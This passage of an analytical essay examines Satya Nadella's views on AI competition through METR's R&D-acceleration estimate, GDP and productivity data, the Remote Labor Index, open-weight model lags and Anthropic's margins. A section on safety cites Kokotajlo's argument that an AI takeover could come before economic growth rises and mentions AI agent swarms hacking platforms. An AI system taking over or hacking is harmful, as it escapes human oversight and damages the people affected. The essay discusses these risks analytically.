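These estimates are uncertain. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Results on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

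The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. The group published quickly and warned that its modeling might contain errors, though it doubted that they would change the main conclusions.

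METR measured Anthropic's pace against its own past, but a lead widens only if one developer speeds up more than its rivals. Suppose two developers each improve by 10 points a month and one is 30 points, or three months, ahead. If both double their pace, the gap is still 30 points, but the follower can cover it in six weeks. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will be 150 points ahead after a year, and the follower will need 15 months to cover that distance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's finding fits what both Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying about their own work, so Anthropic may well not be alone in speeding up.

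Still, automated research is a harder problem for Nadella than the continual-learning loop. Customers can slow the loop by refusing to share their data or by using several suppliers, but they have no say over what a developer's AI does inside its laboratory. Rivals also find it harder to copy a model that nobody outside the developer can use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos, but that unreleased models rule out this argument. A buyer who compares products on sale might therefore see a close race when one developer has moved well ahead in private. However, that developer would earn nothing from the hidden model and learn nothing from customers' use of it.

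Secrecy may not last, either. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Such theft might prevent a single winner, but it isn't the healthy competition that Nadella has in mind.

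In December 2025 Patel also found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's learning abilities would discover how to learn from experience. A commenter on the essay replied that they would only need to make ordinary research much faster, without any special insight, and that progress that would otherwise take 5 to 15 years might then take 1 to 3. METR's estimate supports the claim of a speed-up, at least at one company, but doesn't show that faster research will produce human-like learning.

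Nadella came closest to an answer in the November 2025 interview, when he warned against designing data centers for one type of model because the owner is always "one tweak away" from a breakthrough that makes the design obsolete. By the same reasoning, a surprising idea from another laboratory could wipe out a leader's advantage. That argument is stronger while people do the research. If AI does most of it, the company with the best AI will probably find the next breakthrough too.

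### Whether better models make scaffolding worthless

Nadella's winner's curse argument also assumes that the lasting value lies in scaffolding. Dylan Patel objected that models would need less of it once they could use a computer as well as a person. Such models would also make it easier to leave Microsoft. Moving a company's records out of Office means paying people to do a long, tedious job, and many companies don't bother. If models could do the job cheaply, as Patel expected, Microsoft could lose customers even while its software was still useful. He also noted that OpenAI's revenue took off once it had a coding model comparable to Anthropic's, which suggests that buyers were paying mainly for the model. But that example also supports Nadella's argument, since OpenAI caught up.

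Nadella agreed that agents would work completely on their own, but said they would still use tools, because an agent with direct access to a program needs fewer tokens than one that operates it through the screen. The developers of such agents already wanted Windows 365, Microsoft's service for renting a Windows computer in the cloud. He also expected people and agents to work together for a long time, during which people would need documents they could read.

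Microsoft can sell tools that save tokens only while the savings are worth more than the price it charges. An agent that can write good software could eventually build its own tools, or a developer could include them. Nadella granted that a model company might generate all the software just in time. "That could also be true," he said, adding that Microsoft would be one too.

That reply relies on Microsoft having a competitive model of its own, and drops the claim that scaffolding protects Microsoft from the developers. If several developers have good models, they can all sell AI coworkers, so worthless scaffolding does not produce a single winner. But it would remove one of the businesses that Nadella expects to survive if one developer does pull ahead.

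## How well economic growth works as a test of AI progress

Nadella thinks people should judge AI by whether the world economy starts growing at 10% a year. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and about 7 years at 10%. After ten years, a world economy of $100 trillion would reach about $134 trillion at 3% growth and $259 trillion at 10%.

Nadella's lowest figure, 5%, is much easier to reach, since ten years of it would take the same economy to only $163 trillion. The test only makes sense for growth after inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, with inflation at 4.7% (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That is nearly 8% growth before subtracting inflation, and slightly higher inflation would bring it to 10% without making anyone better off.

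The growth would also have to last and be worldwide. Single countries have grown very fast without AI. US output rose at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns, and China grew at about 10% a year for roughly three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. But the world as a whole has never grown at 10% a year for long, so if it did, something very unusual would be happening.

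### What would produce 10% growth

Economists often estimate AI's effect with a rule that comes from a 1978 theorem by Charles Hulten. The gain in output is roughly the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by how much cheaper those tasks become. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 20% of output by 35%, the gain would be about 7%. An economy that used to spend $100 on production could make the same things for $93 and use the other $7 to make more.

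That is a one-time gain. The same tasks now cost $13 out of $93, so a second 35% cut would add only about 5% to output, and a third about 3%. Even if AI did those tasks for free, output would rise by 25%, which is less than two and a half years of 10% growth. Further growth from AI would then require it to do new tasks.

Over ten years, 10% growth makes an economy almost twice as big as 3% growth would. By Hulten's rule, AI would have to eliminate about half the cost of everything the economy makes to produce that difference. The rule leaves out new products and the extra investment that growth encourages, so the reduction needed is probably smaller. It would still be very large, which supports Patel's view that 10% growth would need something like AGI.

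The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the labor cost of these tasks by 27%. Labor made up 57% of the total cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Acemoglu expected even less, under 0.6%, because the early studies covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

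Acemoglu's arithmetic is fine, but the 27% came from experiments with early chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces it with a projection based on newer experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. The projection assumes each year of progress in AI models cuts the time a task takes by another 8%. By the middle of the decade, workers would be about 175% more productive on the affected tasks. Multiplying 19.9% by 175.1% by 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, about 28 times his figure.

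This estimate is too high for two reasons. First, it leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, which amounts to assuming that companies will use AI on every task it could affect. That alone makes the result more than four times bigger. Second, it treats the 175% productivity gain as a cost saving, but a saving can't exceed 100% of the cost. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes a job in about 36% of the time, which saves 64%. Using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7% over the decade. The formula is only approximate for changes this large, but even the original 20% comes to less than 2% a year.

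Economic growth could be much faster if AI can do nearly all work. Today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, but it could keep adding machines that need no operators. If $100 of such machinery made $40 of goods a year, and its owners spent half of that on more machinery, the stock of machines would grow by 20% a year. Output would grow just as fast until energy, land or materials ran short. If the machines also did research that improved the next machines, the growth rate would keep rising, which economists call explosive growth.

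Several economic models allow for this. *GATE* (2025) assumes that AI systems trained with more computing power can automate more tasks, and that with enough computing power they can do essentially every task in the economy. It also assumes that, until then, each increase in computing power by a given factor automates roughly the same additional share of work. This formula is used for convenience and could be replaced with another. Nobody knows how much computing power full automation would take, or whether more computing power would be enough.

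Critics of these models reply that the tasks AI can't do will hold back all the others. If AI did a house's design, permits and ordering instantly and for free, the bricklayers would still need months. If AI did 90% of an economy's work for free, output could grow tenfold before the remaining 10% limited it. People would then spend almost all their money on whatever only people could do.

But those remaining tasks would become the most profitable ones to automate, and going from 90% to 99% would multiply output by another ten. The forecasts therefore depend on the last few percent of tasks, and data about the tasks AI does now is very weak evidence about those. Some of them may stay with people for reasons that better AI won't change. As Nadella's point about liability suggests, the law may require a person to approve a diagnosis or a bridge even when a machine could do it.

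### Growth and productivity in 2026

The official figures show nothing like this so far. The IMF put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, so growth slowed while AI improved quickly. A war in the Middle East explains much of the slowdown. According to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026), the war kept oil above $100 a barrel, and strong AI investment offset some of the damage. Growth is also concentrated in fewer countries, with 32 now producing 95% of it, down from 54 in April.

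In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the same pace would produce, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. These rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth close to zero in both the first and last quarters of 2025. Growth over the latest four quarters averaged about 2.2%, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser.

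Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, is a better guide to what AI is doing. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculated the 3.6% before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of output growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, so the next version may be higher. But productivity often jumps when demand is strong, because companies get more out of the staff they have. The 2.1% gain over the whole year, reported in the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is close to the US average since the Second World War.

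### Spending on AI versus getting work out of it

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. A data center adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody later finds a good use for it. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) treats the AI investment boom separately from productivity. When they wrote it, the boom was already affecting GDP figures, while economists were still debating AI's effect on productivity.

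Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, by the first official estimate, US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and software spending grew at 9.6%. Investment in housing fell by 3.3% as data centers crowded out home building.

Much of this money goes abroad, though. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to US investment and subtract $1 billion for imports. US GDP doesn't change, because the servers weren't made in the US. In the third quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly canceled out spending on computers and software in the GDP accounts, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs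 people in the US.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the 2.1% total. The estimate, by Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen, counts construction and subtracts 0.45 points for imported computers.

Much of the disagreement over how much AI adds to US economic growth comes from how economists treat imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman credited investment in information-processing equipment and software with 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the whole year at basically zero, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*. Furman counted what companies spent, including on technology that has little to do with AI. The contribution to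 growth is much smaller once economists subtract imported hardware.

Evidence that AI itself is raising productivity across the economy is weaker. In its October report, as described by the China Securities Journal (2026), the IMF accepts that AI makes people much more efficient at specific tasks but finds limited effects in economy-wide data. The IMF also worries that AI spending pushes up prices in the meantime, because data centers compete with other users for electricity, builders and skilled workers. In its optimistic scenario, in which AI investments pay off well and sooner than expected, world GDP in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in its main forecast. Spread over three years, that is about 0.2 percentage points a year, compared with the roughly seven that Nadella's benchmark requires.

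### Why growth could stay low while AI improves

These figures would reflect poorly on AI if growth responded to it quickly, but it may not. Nadella himself said that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in economic growth. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

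Reorganizing work can make productivity look worse at first. If a firm with 100 employees takes ten off their normal jobs for a year to redesign the business around AI, it sells about 10% less with the same staff. The redesign may be very valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. If many firms did this at once, measured productivity would fall shortly before it rose.

Slow adoption also makes the 10% benchmark harder to reach. If a technology eventually raises every firm's output by half, and all firms adopt it within five years, it adds about 10% of today's output each year. If adoption takes 25 years, it adds about 2%. Nadella expects AI to take 20 or 25 years to spread, so a very useful technology could fall short of his benchmark the whole time. To lift growth from 3% to 10% for 25 years, AI would have to make the economy about five times as large as it would otherwise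 have been.

GDP also leaves out things that people don't pay for. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a letter they would once have paid a lawyer $200 to write, GDP is $200 lower until they spend the money on something else. Statisticians try to adjust for improvements in quality, such as when a new computer is faster than the old one at the same price. But they can hardly do this for a free product, or for a doctor whose diagnoses improve while the price of a visit stays the same.

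This is a good reason to think that the official figures understate AI's benefits, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the world economy were growing at 10% and the statistics showed 3%, they would leave out about $7 trillion of new value in the first year, or roughly $850 per person, and more each year after that. It is hard to believe that free chatbots are already worth that much on average when most people don't use them.

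Laws could also keep very capable AI from raising growth much. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world in which governments stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, which make up a large part of people's spending. AI might then be a superb tool without making everybody rich, and someone judging AI by GDP would conclude that it was mediocre.

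### Dangerous abilities can come first

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project raised the most serious objection, which is about safety, years before Nadella proposed his test. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that growth is overrated as a way to judge how soon and how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. According to the post's alternative title, an AI takeover might happen before GDP accelerates.

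Kokotajlo was arguing with people who defined powerful AI by its economic effects. He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. With growth at 3%, that means 30% a year. Her definition is better than Nadella's because it covers what AI could do before companies adopt it. But nobody can look up that hypothetical growth rate, and the definition still leaves out abilities that don't make money.

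Economic growth from AI depends on millions of companies adopting it, changing how they work and selling more. A cyberattack takes only one person or AI system with the ability and intent to carry it out. A developer can also use AI to speed up AI research in its own laboratory without selling it to anybody. If the most dangerous abilities don't depend on wide adoption, growth would be a very late warning of them.

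Events in 2026 fit Kokotajlo's argument. World economic growth slowed that year, but METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and swarms of AI agents hacked online platforms. These events show that AI can gain serious abilities while GDP looks ordinary, though they don't show that a takeover is coming.

One commenter on the post suggested looking at individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, because growth would probably speed up in a few countries first, but he thought most of his points still held. Switching to US figures would give an earlier signal of economic change, but there would still be a lag between a laboratory having an ability and the economy using it.

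Nadella could fairly answer that he proposed growth as a measure of whether AI is paying off, and that he has other reasons to worry about safety. His December essay treats the safety of ever larger models as a separate question. But it would be a mistake to tell regulators or the public that AI can't be very powerful yet because growth is only 3%.

### Nordhaus's wider set of tests

Growth still has one big advantage over most measures of AI, because an AI company can't choose the result. The BEA also checks its figures by measuring the economy in two ways, from what people spend and from what they earn. In the third quarter, the two methods gave growth of 4.3% and 4.4%. But quarterly figures are rough, and the BEA revised its estimate by 0.9 percentage points in a month, about as much as AI's whole contribution to growth in a typical quarter.

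AI companies can also raise GDP just by building a lot. Nadella recognized this problem when he told Patel that the growth "can't just be supply-side". Productivity is a better benchmark than total output because it is harder to raise by building, and using it would keep population growth from counting as AI progress.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking several economic statistics at once. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI cause growth to rise sharply and keep rising. He modeled an economy approaching that point, worked out what its statistics would look like, and compared them with real ones.

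In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus says the key question is substitutability, meaning how easily companies can replace other inputs with information technology. *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, gives an example in which the elasticity of substitution between computers and labor is 1.25, so companies use about 1.25% more computers per worker when computers become 1% cheaper relative to workers. A 10% price cut would then raise spending on computers by nearly 3% relative to wages. As computers keep getting cheaper, they make up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays the same.

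If the elasticity were 0.75, the same price cut would reduce relative spending on computers by nearly 3%. Companies would be short of workers, and cheaper computers would matter less and less. So the disagreement about tasks that AI can't do is partly about this elasticity. AI could also raise the elasticity, since an agent that does a whole job replaces a worker far more easily than a spreadsheet does.

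Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, including that productivity growth should accelerate and that the share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers should rise toward 100%. When he checked the data, productivity growth was slowing, and the evidence went against four of the six predictions. He concluded that a singularity wasn't near. *Are We Approaching the Singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

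Nordhaus's evidence comes from before ChatGPT, so newer data are worth checking. US productivity grew 2.1% over the past year, which still shows no clear acceleration. Capital's share of income may be rising, since labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter while prices rose, leaving more of each sale for owners. Profits rose by $206 billion that quarter, after rising by $384 billion the quarter before. Investment in computers is also growing far faster than investment in housing, as it would in his model.

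A couple of quarters of data are weak evidence, because profits and labor costs fluctuate. But the shift toward computers, and perhaps toward owners, has started before any clear rise in productivity. A government that followed several of these numbers might notice a transformation sooner than one waiting for 10% growth.

### Tests of paid work

Testing AI directly on work that customers have paid for can give an earlier signal than economic growth. For the Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents the same instructions and files that freelancers had received for finished projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. People judged whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for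 Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model.

That is a huge change in 13 months, and growth barely moved. The index measures which projects AI can finish, while GDP depends on how people then use it. The index covers only self-contained projects done on a computer, which leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client, working in a team or physical labor. A developer could also raise its score by training its models on similar projects, although it is harder to fake a good building plan than a correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

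Even with a success rate of 41.3%, AI might not let clients replace 41.3% of freelancers, because clients have to check its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an AI attempt costs $5, and the client spends $30 worth of time checking it. If the client hires the freelancer whenever the AI fails, the average cost is $35 plus 58.7% of $200, or about $152, which saves 24%. If checking takes $90 worth of time, the average cost rises to about $212, more than hiring the freelancer from the start. So better ways of checking AI's work might raise growth as much as better AI.

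Even the 24% saving wouldn't transform the economy by itself. If work like this made up 20% of output, a generous assumption, Hulten's rule gives a one-time gain of about 5%. The gain would grow if AI succeeded more often or spread to more kinds of work. The index gives some idea of how fast the success rate is rising.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
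| World growth after inflation | 3.1% forecast for 2026 | Whether the world is getting richer much faster | Abilities that few people use yet, free products, or who benefits |
| US productivity | Up 2.1% in a year | Whether people are producing more per hour | How much of the change AI caused |
| Nordhaus's tests | Four of six failed in his data | Whether several parts of the economy are changing together | Abilities that stay inside a laboratory |
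| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% in November 2026 | How often an agent can finish certain paid projects | Whether clients would save money, or how AI does at other work |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Models improving about twice as fast | Whether AI may be speeding up its own development | Any benefit to the wider economy |

If world growth reached 10% and stayed there, that would be stronger evidence than any test score that AI had changed the economy. Growth of 3% is much weaker evidence in the other direction, because it can mean that AI isn't very useful, that companies haven't learned to use it, or that its most important abilities aren't for sale. The Remote Labor Index makes the first explanation hard to believe for computer work, and METR's study is a reason to take the last one seriously.

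## Whether AI models are becoming interchangeable

Nadella's prediction that no single developer will take the whole market depends on how quickly rivals catch up and how easily customers can switch. He gave no figures for either at the time, but by late 2026 several groups had measured both. Their results also bear on his winner's curse argument that a developer spends a fortune on a model and a copy then turns it into a commodity.

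A commodity is a product like wheat, which buyers choose mainly on price because one seller's is as good as another's. Someone who says AI models are becoming a commodity might mean that a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, that customers can replace one company's model with another's, or that developers earn thin margins. All three are true of wheat, but one can be true without the others. The price of a calculation has fallen for decades, yet Nvidia still dominates the market for AI chips and makes enormous profits there.

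### The price of a given ability

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

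Other estimates differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found the cost of solving one set of math problems fell 24.5-fold a year, but only 3.2-fold for another set. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The age of the ability probably explains some of the difference. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of an ability falls 75-fold a year when it is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and GPT-4 came out in 2023. Their 13-fold figure is an average, so it is a poor forecast for any particular task.

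Nils Lehr, commenting on the study, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so customers may be paying less than the technology costs. These subsidies can't explain much of a 725-fold fall in price, though, because a company that sold at a 725th of its costs would soon run out of money.

These figures describe abilities that companies already sell, and the newest model can still be expensive. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, lists a price of $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose only one model can reliably check a type of contract that a lawyer checks for $200. Its developer could charge $100, even if each check used only $2 of computing. Once three companies have such a model, they will undercut one another until the price is much closer to $2.

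Roodman and Bye suggest that a brief premium of this kind may be why prices fall fastest at first. At their early rate of decline, 66% a quarter, the price of a $1 task would fall to 34 cents after three months, 12 cents after six and 4 cents after nine. A developer that matched those prices and sold the same number of tasks every quarter would earn two-thirds of the year's revenue in the first three months. It would have to sell far more tasks, or keep adding new abilities, to keep its revenue from falling.

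Nadella expects customers to move routine work to cheap open-weight models. But Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading developers are also cutting the cost of any given ability, as with the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer who wants last year's ability for less can often buy it from the same company, which earns less per task but keeps the customer.

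### How far behind the open models are

A developer can charge a premium for an ability only until someone else offers it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

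The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Nadella relies on open models to limit the price of closed ones. For a bank or government department that won't use Chinese models, the best open model available is about twice as far behind as it is for customers who will.

Other tests mostly give longer delays. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was about three months, so the gap was not obviously closing. The delay can be longer still in specialized work, as Barry found for hacking and computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

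| What the test measures | Date | Delay for the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can finish | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
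| Hacking and computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

By Mozilla's calculation, the length of task that closed models can finish half the time has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead over open models means they can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long. If an open model can manage a seven-hour job, the best closed one can manage a twelve-hour job. That difference matters a lot to a customer with twelve-hour jobs but not to one whose jobs take an hour.

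These tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes a bias in the other direction, since private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and bugs at those companies can lower the scores.

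Copying seems to be getting faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into eras and uses tests suited to each one. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which most experts consider the start of the era of agents.

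Matching a leading model also takes less computation than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a fivefold difference would fit Nadella's account of the winner's curse.

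These delays are all counted from the day a closed model went on sale. Cloutier and colleagues note that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing the related Fable 5 to the public. Counting from the end of training would put Amazon's Ergo about nine and a half months behind at its release, instead of just under six.

### How often the top place changes hands

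OpenAI and Google were practically tied in closed models last winter. The highest score in Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Google on November 18, 2025, back to OpenAI on December 11, to Google again on February 19, and to OpenAI on March 5. Google's first lead was about 3.5 points and each later lead was about one point or less, while the margins of error were about ten points wide.

It is less clear that this has continued. Raschka traces the scores of Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro back to Claude models released in June and September, and finds Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead in December. That is consistent with Anthropic having led for longer than anyone did last winter, though OpenAI may have led at times in between. Two or three data points are too few to show whether Anthropic's lead is growing, as Patel's continual-learning loop would predict.

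A high score also doesn't guarantee customers. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but not in actual use, because Anthropic had built better software around its model. In their daily work, they prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 scores higher. They think this is partly because of Anthropic's tools and partly because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests.

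This supports Nadella's view that scaffolding matters. But a model developer had the winning scaffolding, whereas he had expected the advantage to go to companies such as Microsoft that could put any model inside their software.

### Customers who use several models

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers and found that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this to tooling, since closed models usually come with security certifications and a provider to run them. Mozilla promotes open source, so it would probably rather attribute the gap to the tools than to the models.

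Customers also switch between models. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. It cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Nadella warns that a supplier can become a rival in this way, but Spellbook was able to turn to another supplier.

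Nadella said in 2025 that a company with its own data and scaffolding could take an open model and train it further. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, did something very close to this when it built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor can now serve its users without sending every request to Anthropic or OpenAI.

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models, so its usage data show how customers behave when switching is easy. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there were open-weight. Google received the most requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on August 3, although the top score on Epoch AI's index changed hands at least four times in that period. So even these customers didn't switch to every new leader. They are also unusual, because a company that is happy with one supplier has little need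 for OpenRouter.

If the models were interchangeable, hardly anyone would pay extra for one. In Mozilla's comparison, the leading open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30% as much, but customers kept buying Claude. Some paid for convenience or security, and others for abilities that may not show up in a general index. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating of professional work, which means that judges comparing the two would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time.

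### Which models Microsoft uses

Microsoft's choices are useful evidence because it didn't have to buy a model from anybody. In November 2025 it had a license to OpenAI's models through 2032, and Nadella told Patel that Microsoft would use them "to the maximum" across its products. It was still using Anthropic's models in GitHub Copilot. It also used its own image model in Copilot and Bing, partly to save money, and its own audio model in Copilot. Nadella said what matters is how well the product does a particular job, and that Microsoft could bring down the cost afterwards.

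Microsoft offered programmers Anthropic's models even though it already had rights to OpenAI's. It would have had no reason to do so if the models had been interchangeable for programmers, so they must have cared about the difference. But Microsoft could also move work from one company's models to the other's, which let it avoid depending on a single developer.

GitHub went further that autumn with Agent HQ, which was to put coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and xAI in one subscription. A programmer could assign work to several agents at once and compare the results. Nadella called Agent HQ "the cable TV of all these AI agents."

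### What developers earn

In the same interview, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's margin on inference, the share of its sales left after paying to run the models, had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all become competitive by then, so margins should have fallen if AI models were a commodity.

The figures for 2026 are less comfortable for Anthropic, but they don't look like a commodity business either. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated a gross margin of about 44% in the second quarter. That isn't directly comparable with Dylan Patel's figure, because gross margin can include costs besides running the models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the company's own results:

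| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. A 15% margin is modest for a software company, but Anthropic also pays for training its next models out of the same revenue.

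Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on computing that it had to buy at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. Competition played a smaller part. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or roughly 3% of the $17.6 billion or so that Anthropic would otherwise have taken in.

That is far smaller than the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given ability, because customers keep buying newer abilities and many more tokens. According to Sacra's figures, those who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. Anthropic's sales therefore grow even as last year's abilities become almost free. This can't continue at the same speed forever, and if customers decide that the models are good enough, their spending could start to fall with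 the price.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also renew the premium by releasing new models before open models catch up. Cloutier and colleagues found that the two companies had released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, down from 120 days before that. Open models are three or four months behind, so by the time a free one matches a closed model, customers who want the best have usually moved on to a newer closed model. Nadella's winner's curse would be much more severe if releases slowed down.

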